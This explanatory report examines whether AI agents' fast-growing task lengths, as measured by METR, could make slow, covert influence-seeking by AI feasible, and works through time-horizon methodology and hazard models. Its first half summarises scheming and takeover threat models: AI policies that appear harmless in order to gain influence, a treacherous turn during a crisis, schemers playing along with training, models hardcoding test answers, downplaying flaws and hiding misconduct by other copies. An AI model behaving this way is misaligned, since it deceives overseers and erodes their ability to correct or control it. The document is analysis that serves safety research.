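# AI agents' growing task lengths as evidence on when slow, covert influence-seeking could become feasible

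## What slow influence-seeking is and what it would require

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to write and run code, read files, browse the web and send messages, carrying on from one step to the next with little human help. Researchers gauge agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured as the time a skilled human would need. That length is growing quickly, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Agents now often finish software tasks that take people a day or more. This raises the question of when an agent could sustain a covert effort for months or years and gain more power than anyone meant to give it.

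Influence-seeking here means behaviour that tends to gain or keep power, resources or control over decisions beyond what the assigned task requires. It is slow when the gains come from many small steps over months or years and no human recognises the pattern. An agent that handles a company's purchasing might take over choosing suppliers, then producing the forecasts managers use to judge those choices, and eventually drafting the rules on who may overrule the agent. Each step could pass for sensible delegation. The definition applies whether or not the system wants anything in the human sense, and asking whether such a campaign is feasible does not assume that any existing system has this aim.

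### Why training might favour influence-seekers

Much of the later discussion builds on the account that AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued against the stereotype of a single malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else.

His argument starts from the way machine learning searches through an enormous number of policies (learned ways of turning situations into actions) and keeps refining the ones that score well. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world in some detail, a few of them may happen to favour their own influence. Those would score well too, because a policy has to score well to be used. Christiano gave a simple example in the comments under the post. A competent policy whose goal is to have paperclips in the very long run can work out that a low training error serves that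 goal. It therefore achieves a low error, and training may keep it. Its score alone doesn't distinguish it from a policy that simply does the task.

Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy. Influence is useful for a great many goals, while the goal the developers intend is one narrow target, which makes influence-seekers more likely. But training changes a policy in small steps, so it may reach one that does roughly the right thing while influence-seeking is still too crude to earn a good score. He found this only partly reassuring, because if the policy's grasp of the intended goal is still imperfect later on, a little more influence-seeking could raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal would. He concluded that it was "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less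 likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it. He was reasoning from the structure of training, before agents of the present kind existed, and his argument depends mostly on the claim that goals for which influence is useful are common among the policies training can reach.

While an influence-seeking policy is weak, its best strategy is to be useful and look harmless. Christiano imagined systems that earn money for their owners, or give reasonable policy advice so that people consult them more widely. Screening does not obviously help, because if overseers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain it.

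The sudden failure comes from a change in circumstances and doesn't require a change in the systems' policy. At some point society depends on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. From then on, good behaviour no longer benefits the systems, and those that had behaved well for years might stop at about the same time, most likely during a war, a serious cyberattack or some other shock. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens. In a comment on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo thought this closely matched the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", where an AI prepares covertly and acts once it is strong enough.

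Another commenter, Donald Hobson, objected that systems which learn by trial and error would cause several public scandals before they learned which misdeeds go unnoticed, and that the resulting mistrust would slow their adoption. That seems right for systems that can learn only from their own mistakes, but the objection is weaker for systems that can predict what their overseers would notice. Christiano did expect some early failures, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. He worried that people who got good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one, and so never become alarmed enough to pay for a real remedy.

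In this account, the weak system needs little long-range skill. It does its job well and waits, and people increase its influence by giving it more to do. An agent that engineers its own advancement over several years would need far more of that skill, and evidence about task length bears most directly on that kind of agent.

### Loss of influence that no system aims at

The other half of Christiano's post describes how people could lose control without any influence-seeker. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that are measurable over short periods. It can reduce reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and raise a person's wealth on paper more easily than their effective control over resources. As companies, police forces and legislatures do more of their work by trial and error against such measures, human reasoning has less influence over what they do. There may never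 be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

From outside, this drift could look much like slow influence-seeking, and Christiano saw no clean line between a measure that has broken down and a system that has stopped pursuing it. But unlike slow influence-seeking, drift doesn't require AI systems to plan, remember anything from one month to the next, or keep secrets. A society could in principle drift this way with agents that never finish a task longer than an hour. Growing task lengths are therefore poor evidence for or against drift, but they matter when an agent has to keep pursuing the same goal over time.

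### Goals that outlast the training episode

To pursue influence over a year, an AI needs a goal that still matters to it a year later, and it is not obvious why training would produce one. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this problem at length, focusing on "schemers", models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. A schemer must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must also care about what happens after the training episode ends, and judge that scoring well now will bring more power, to itself or to other AIs, later.

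Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training actively pushes a model to optimise. If training adjusts a model based on an action's consequences up to a month later, the episode lasts a month, even if engineers use the word for a different period. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the episode ends. Training doesn't directly push a model towards such goals, because its adjustments can't depend on those later events. It also penalises a model for giving up reward within the episode to gain something later. But a model that pursues its later goal by scoring well during the episode gives up no reward, so it avoids this penalty.

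Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, though he grants that the argument just given applies equally to an episode of five minutes and one of a year. His more concrete reason is that a long-range goal is of little use without supporting habits of thought. A model trained on month-long episodes will have more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and a better understanding of them. He also has a hunch, which he admits he cannot justify, that such a model would come to care about the indefinite future more easily than one trained on five-minute episodes. He adds that simplicity does not support the hunch, since "five minutes" is not clearly a simpler idea than "a month".

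The case that looks more worrying arises from ordinary commercial demand. Suppose a company wants a model that maximises profit over the coming year. It cannot run many year-long episodes, so it rewards short stretches of behaviour according to its guess about where they will lead. The model may simply learn to please whoever makes the guesses. But if the method works, the company has deliberately given the model a beyond-episode goal, with only crude control over which one. An assessor may be able to tell that this week's behaviour bodes well for profit in three years but not what harm it will do elsewhere by then, so training could instil any of several long-term goals that produce similar behaviour in the short term.

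Episode length also matters more directly, because a model that cares only about reward within a month-long episode would still have reason to help seize control of the reward process if this paid off before the month ended. A campaign lasting a few weeks might therefore not need a goal that extends beyond the episode, but one lasting years almost certainly would, unless developers found a way to train on episodes that long.

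### Capability and propensity

Christiano's and Carlsmith's arguments are about propensity, or what a system tends to do, whereas measurements of task length capture capability, or what it can do. A model might be able to keep up a deception for two years but have no tendency to try, while another might constantly seek influence but give itself away in the first week.

The misbehaviour developers already see is mostly short-sighted. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes models that write the expected answers to test cases into their code, or play down problems in their work, to score well. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI, calls the motives behind this behaviour "fitness-seeking". Many of these motives don't extend years ahead, because training rewarded only more immediate results, so they would be a poor basis for a long campaign. The exception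 is what Redwood calls a "deployment influence-seeker", a model whose goal is to remain the system that does the work. Such a model would have reason to hide its own misconduct, and sometimes that of other copies.

Observing a model in training may not reveal which kind of motive it has. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern's actions cause it to have influence once the model is in use. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, three families of motive do well by that standard. They are fitness-seeking, scheming (pursuing something that influence would bring), and "kludges" (bundles of more remote motives that happen to add up to high-scoring behaviour). A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training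 can lead to radically different results afterwards, depending on the motive behind it. The post also concedes that the selection model leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own aims, which could matter a good deal over years.

So a long time horizon (the task length at which an agent should succeed about half the time) is not in itself evidence that an agent wants power. The two are still somewhat related if Carlsmith is right that training on long tasks makes long-range goals a little more likely. He gave a gut estimate of about 25% for the probability of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human and that developers train with standard methods on varied long tasks.

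### What a campaign would need

An agent with the propensity to seek influence this way would still need to work competently over long efforts, keep a steady purpose, conceal what it was doing, and retain access to people and systems, all for as long as the campaign lasted.

Competence means making and revising plans, keeping track of what has happened, and recovering from mistakes, across work that would take a person months. How hard this is depends largely on how much help the agent gets. In a note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) says a three-year time horizon might mean that an AI could replace a human on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. METR's tests involve no back-and-forth with a human, so they can't settle which meaning is right. A covert campaign would be closer to the second, harder case, because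 the agent could not ask a manager for feedback on the work it was hiding.

An AI's long-term aim has to survive the end of each session, retraining, and replacement by newer models. Carlsmith asks whether values that survived one round of training would last through later rounds, long enough to be safe from modification. Redwood Research expects motives to shift during use as well. One copy of a model might adopt an ambitious aim, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass it to other copies through memory files or shared context. Such shifts could also erase an aim within a year. Redwood argues that long-term aims would tend to prevail, because short-term ones give a system little reason to protect its future influence.

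Concealment is easy while the agent's visible work is genuinely good, as in the early stage Christiano describes. It becomes harder once the agent does things it must explain away. Carlsmith points out that discovery would end the campaign and also give developers a real case to study and to show others as a warning. He thinks a schemer might therefore try nothing until it was extremely confident of success, and alert overseers could make that confidence hard to reach.

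People grant an agent its accounts, tools and permissions, and they withdraw them for ordinary reasons, such as a cheaper model or the end of a contract. Influence over decisions also depends on relationships with particular people, who may change jobs. METR observes that most months-long human tasks require collaboration, whereas every task in its suite is self-contained.

An agent that lacked any one of these would probably fail, so any given agent seems unlikely to succeed. But companies run many copies at once, and Redwood Research notes that an ambitious motive that can spread may only have to arise once. The overall chance of success is therefore not necessarily low, even if each copy is unlikely to succeed.

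### Three clocks

"A campaign lasting two years" can refer to three different quantities. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the work. Running time is how long the AI takes to do it. Calendar time is the time that passes in the world from start to finish, including waiting.

A hypothetical agent in a company's finance department is trying to gain control over how the company divides its budget. Every quarter it spends an hour preparing analyses and memos that would take a skilled analyst a 40-hour week, then waits for the quarterly meeting at which managers decide whether to widen its remit. Over two years, it completes eight of these rounds. The work would take the analyst 320 hours, or about two work-months at 167 hours each, but the agent runs for only eight hours.

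A week's work in an hour is fast for current agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, the eight rounds would take 64 hours of running time. The campaign would still last two years, because working faster does not bring forward a budget meeting, a promotion or an election. Throughout those two years, the agent would also face audits, staff changes and the risk of being replaced, however little of that time it spent working.

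The 320 hours of work are also not necessarily a single 320-hour task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could work on them in parallel. If each quarter's memos depend heavily on what the agent learned and concealed in earlier quarters, the campaign is one long task. If a short handover file is enough, it is closer to eight tasks of a week each. A two-year campaign therefore does not in itself require a two-year time horizon. This one might require a horizon of two work-months, or of only a week if the agent has good notes.

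## How task length is measured and how fast it has grown

The hypothetical agent in the finance department needed a time horizon of at least a week, and perhaps two work-months. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, according to Kinniment and colleagues. METR estimates such figures from a curve, and its estimates for leading models have often been uncertain by a factor of two or more. The rate at which the estimates rise is more certain, though it depends on which years and tasks are included.

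### Tasks and human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced METR's method, which uses human working time to place models of very different ability on one scale.

The study used 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person at most 30 seconds. In one, which takes about three seconds, the person picks the shell script (a file of commands for the computer) from a list of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of mostly software problems that take between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

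A typical nine-minute task is to find and fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation. One task that takes a person just under an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules only from example files. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster by using a graphics chip, without breaking any of its features. A program scores every answer, so each task must have a result a computer can check.

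METR measured how long the tasks take by timing paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. This average excludes failed attempts, and on HCAST and RE-Bench people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human time.

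The people METR hired had never seen the projects before, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It accepts that someone who knew the project would probably need less time.

### From repeated runs to a time horizon

METR first tries each model on a small set of tasks with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns their results. It then fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. Next, the agent attempts each task in the main set several times, starting afresh each time. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR's more recent procedure uses six.

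Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, the agent must match a human standard to pass. For RE-Bench, that standard is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program and correct the results.

METR then finds the S-shaped curve that best fits each model's passes and failures. It gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

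$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. Some tasks belong to families of close variants, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Sixteen variants of one problem then count as much as four unrelated tasks.

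Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the model should succeed with any chosen probability:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 137 minutes (2 hours 17 minutes). Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* that relayed METR's results. For an 80% chance of success, the bracket in the formula equals one quarter, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), which gives a β of about 0.82. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 89% of tasks that take a person ten minutes and 26% of tasks that take eight hours, a full day's work.

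The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon mostly describes an agent's results across a collection of tasks, not its odds on each one. When GPT-5 attempted tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If METR's curve gave the right odds and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs on a task would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. So an agent with a one-week horizon could probably do some week-long jobs almost every time and others almost never, and we could not tell from its horizon which kind a particular job was.

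### The record from 2019 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain, which suggested that growth had sped up.

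In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, for a new total of 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR used the new suite to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models, and has since applied it to newer models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
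| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |

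The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction METR made in March 2026, and the others are as METR published them in January. Changing the task suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed.

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the measured growth rate since 2023 increased. The rate since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the models before GPT-4.

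| Models counted | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the measured doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models. The starting year makes a bigger difference. The doubling time measured from 2024 is less than half the one measured from 2019.

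Meanwhile, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and no task in the suite was longer than about 30 hours. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had times measured from human attempts, and the rest had estimated times. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

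Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results that included much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also added tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. This confirms that the doubling time in recent years has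 been shorter than the original estimate of seven months, but it does not show that growth accelerated further after January.

Press accounts made the result sound somewhat larger. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A 40-hour week is almost 50% longer than 27 hours. The same article and Newsroom America's describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but the figure in 2025 was seven months. Four months is close to the rate METR later found for models since 2023.

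The main figures roughly agree with one another. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to a little over seven hours by November 2026, twenty months later. Growing from one hour to 27 hours in that time requires doubling every 4.2 months. The comparison is approximate because METR used different tasks at the two dates.

A single new model can be a misleading guide to the pace of growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. By March, after Opus 4.6 had measured about 12 hours, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She also warned against taking the Opus 4.6 figure literally, because METR had few very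 long tasks and had often estimated how long they take people instead of timing them. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast.

### How far the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon

An agent that fails half the time is of limited use for unchecked work, and it would be poorly suited to a covert campaign, where a failure might expose it. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon. For the models in the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

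The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons looked far wider for Opus 4.6. METR first published a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, almost fourteen times shorter. The model seemed able to finish half of the tasks that take a person nearly two working days, but to reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about an hour or less.

Part of this gap came from a mistake in the original fitting procedure. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve puts the 50% point too high and the 80% point too low. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon rose to about 1 hour 10 minutes, leaving a gap of about tenfold.

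Even the corrected gap may be too wide because of the curve's shape. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds or minutes, but real models occasionally do. Because such failures are so unlikely under the formula, a handful of them can make the whole curve shallower, and there are too few very long tasks to counteract this.

METR demonstrated the effect by altering the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The ratio between the two horizons shrank to about 4.5, back within the range that Kwa and colleagues had found for earlier models.

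Jonas Moss makes a stronger criticism, arguing in a February 2026 post cited by Nguyen and Fithian that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. In METR's own checks, other reasonable curves at most doubled the 80% horizon of recent models. METR's 80% figures are probably good enough to show that the tasks models complete dependably are several times shorter than those they complete half the time, but they are a weak basis for saying exactly how many times shorter. For the models behind the 27-hour figure, a fourfold to tenfold gap would mean an 80% horizon of about three to seven hours.

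Higher standards of reliability are even harder to measure. The formula gives a 99% horizon for any model, including about half a minute for GPT-5, but that part of the curve depends on very short tasks, which the formula fits badly. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them properly would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Estimating how failures build up over a long task therefore requires other kinds of evidence.

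### What other analyses change

The absolute horizons are sensitive to many reasonable choices. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR fitted the same data in about a dozen ways, some of which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same steepness, β, for every model, apparently because the suite is too small to estimate a separate steepness reliably for each one.

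A few tasks can also change the estimate considerably. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could in principle train on those tasks. Without them, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 always passed one task that its predecessor always failed, and did much better on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the difference to the model being particularly good at the kind of optimisation problem RE-Bench contains, and to a few such problems strongly affecting the estimate.

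The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. This noise matters most for the longest tasks, whose recorded times are more likely to be too long than too short, because a task can appear near the top of the range either because it is very long or because its recorded time is too high.

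METR estimated the effect of noise in the data by adding more, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating to what they might be without any. That lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes without the public tasks. This extrapolation is uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

Most of these adjustments lower the recent horizons, but at least one raises them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in human times. Including failed human attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. Accounting for the uncertainty also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times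 as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. To see why, suppose METR had recorded every task as twice as long as it really was. Every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that if the suite happens to contain easy tasks, all the models' horizons rise together, so the slope of the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon.

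An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler identifies one that cannot be tested with the public data. METR may have assigned its harder tasks to more capable people, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. METR would then underestimate the length of long tasks more than that of short ones. This would understate recent models' horizons more than older models', so the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

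Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that every tenfold increase in human time is an equal increase in difficulty for an AI. They estimated the relationship from data on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models instead. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between about two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

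To check whether this was a real improvement, they divided the task families into five groups, fitted their models to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth, doing this for each group in turn. Both models scored better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 period. For the strongest AIs, the methods gave nearly the same curves.

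The flat stretch therefore has little effect on the recent estimates, but it means that some of the apparent earlier progress, from about four minutes to 15, required only a small gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential trend, since none of the statistical models use release dates. They also estimated each AI's general ability on the suite without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. So METR's chart seems to track software ability well even in the range where its conversion into human time is questionable.

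There is less agreement on whether growth has been exponential. According to METR, an exponential curve fits the models up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling comes faster than the last. Moss argues that METR's data cannot distinguish between different trajectories. The two positions are closer than they sound, because several curves can fit a few years of data and still diverge widely later. Whichever curve is right, the horizon has been doubling in months and has risen from about an hour to more than a day since early 2025.

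An error in the horizon itself has a fairly small effect on timing. At one doubling every 3.6 months, growth makes up for an error of a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every later doubling. If the right figure is 197 days rather than 89, each milestone takes more than twice as long to reach.

All of this concerns tasks of up to a few days. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks. Difficulty could level off again beyond a day, in which case agents might move from day-long tasks to week-long ones unusually quickly. It could also rise steeply, and agents would then take much longer to reach month-long tasks than the trend implies. METR's original suite contains no task longer than about 30 hours, so it can't be used to tell which of these is more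 likely.

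## How the chance of failure builds up over a long task

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, more than 60 times as long as the longest task in METR's January suite and 74 times the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. Any estimate of how an agent would do on a year-long task therefore depends on an assumption about how the chance of failure grows with task length. Researchers who have analysed the same METR data disagree about this, and their assumptions lead to very different estimates.

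### A constant hazard

Suppose a task consists of many steps, the agent gets each one wrong with the same small probability ε regardless of what came before, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of getting through n steps is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the agent has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, a 25% chance of completing 138, and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the agent has about a 50% chance of completing 693 steps.

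Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's original results. He borrowed his tools from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with deaths and breakdowns. Its central quantity is the hazard, which here means the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human working time. Its chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, much as a radioactive substance decays, and its 50% time horizon h is its half-life:

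$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task just by working a second day. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This curve has only one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon should be about a third as long, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which he thought was close enough, given the noise in the data. A constant hazard would also explain why METR found nearly the same doubling time for both horizons,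 because halving an agent's hazard doubles all its horizons.

Ord drew his exponential curves over METR's charts and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, despite having one fewer parameter. He did not run a formal test but said someone should.

The people in METR's study did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard would mean about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But he pointed out that the human results combined people of different ability, which could produce the same effect even if each person had a constant hazard. In a footnote, he added that something similar could happen with the agents' results if some tasks were harder per minute than others.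 Much of the later disagreement is about this possibility.

### The case for a falling hazard

Gus Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted a more flexible curve to find out whether agents' hazards depart from simple compounding, as cancer risk does across species. The title refers to the epidemiologist Richard Peto's observation that large, long-lived animals do not get cancer in proportion to their size. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but far less than a thousand times the cancer, probably because whales evolved better ways of suppressing errors.

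He used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for modelling breakdowns. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

The shape parameter κ controls how the hazard changes during the task. When κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

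Hamilton estimated a κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but their κ was not clearly different from that of weaker models. With a κ of 0.6, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work would have a 35% chance of getting through two days' work.

In February 2026, Ord gave up his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He concluded that agents probably do better than he had thought on tasks much longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on much shorter ones. He also noted that if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would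 be more likely to finish a very long task.

METR's own log-logistic curve also implies a falling hazard when its slope β is 1 or less, as it is for most recent models. Once a task is much longer than the horizon, this hazard is roughly β/t, so it halves each time the completed length doubles. A Weibull hazard with κ = 0.6 falls more slowly, by about a quarter with each doubling.

Nobody has found good grounds for choosing between these two curves. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven. METR (2026) found that both curves predicted results about equally well on families of tasks left out of the fit. Even the exponential can be hard to distinguish from METR's curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems, and the two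 curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar time horizons.

The curves are close together around the 50% point, where most of the useful data are, but diverge at both ends. According to Ord, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. METR estimates that measuring that horizon directly would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, with faults in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but he stressed that the choice was open.

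### Why a mixture of tasks can look like a falling hazard

METR compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this comparison cannot determine whether the hazard rises or falls during any one task.

An agent might have a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 100 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. If half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, it would complete 93% of the easy ten-hour tasks and 0.1% of the hard ones, or 47% overall. For 20-hour tasks, it would complete 87% of the easy ones and practically none of the hard ones, or 44% overall.

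The agent never becomes more reliable as it works, although someone who saw only the overall figures would think that an agent that gets through ten hours hardly ever fails in the next ten. It already fails almost all the hard tasks at ten hours, so making them longer barely lowers the overall success rate. The remaining successes come from easy tasks, which have a low hazard.

This effect could be large enough to account for Hamilton's results. Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and fitted a Weibull curve to the combined data. The estimated shape parameter was 0.53, which would suggest a hazard falling somewhat faster than Hamilton found for the leading models.

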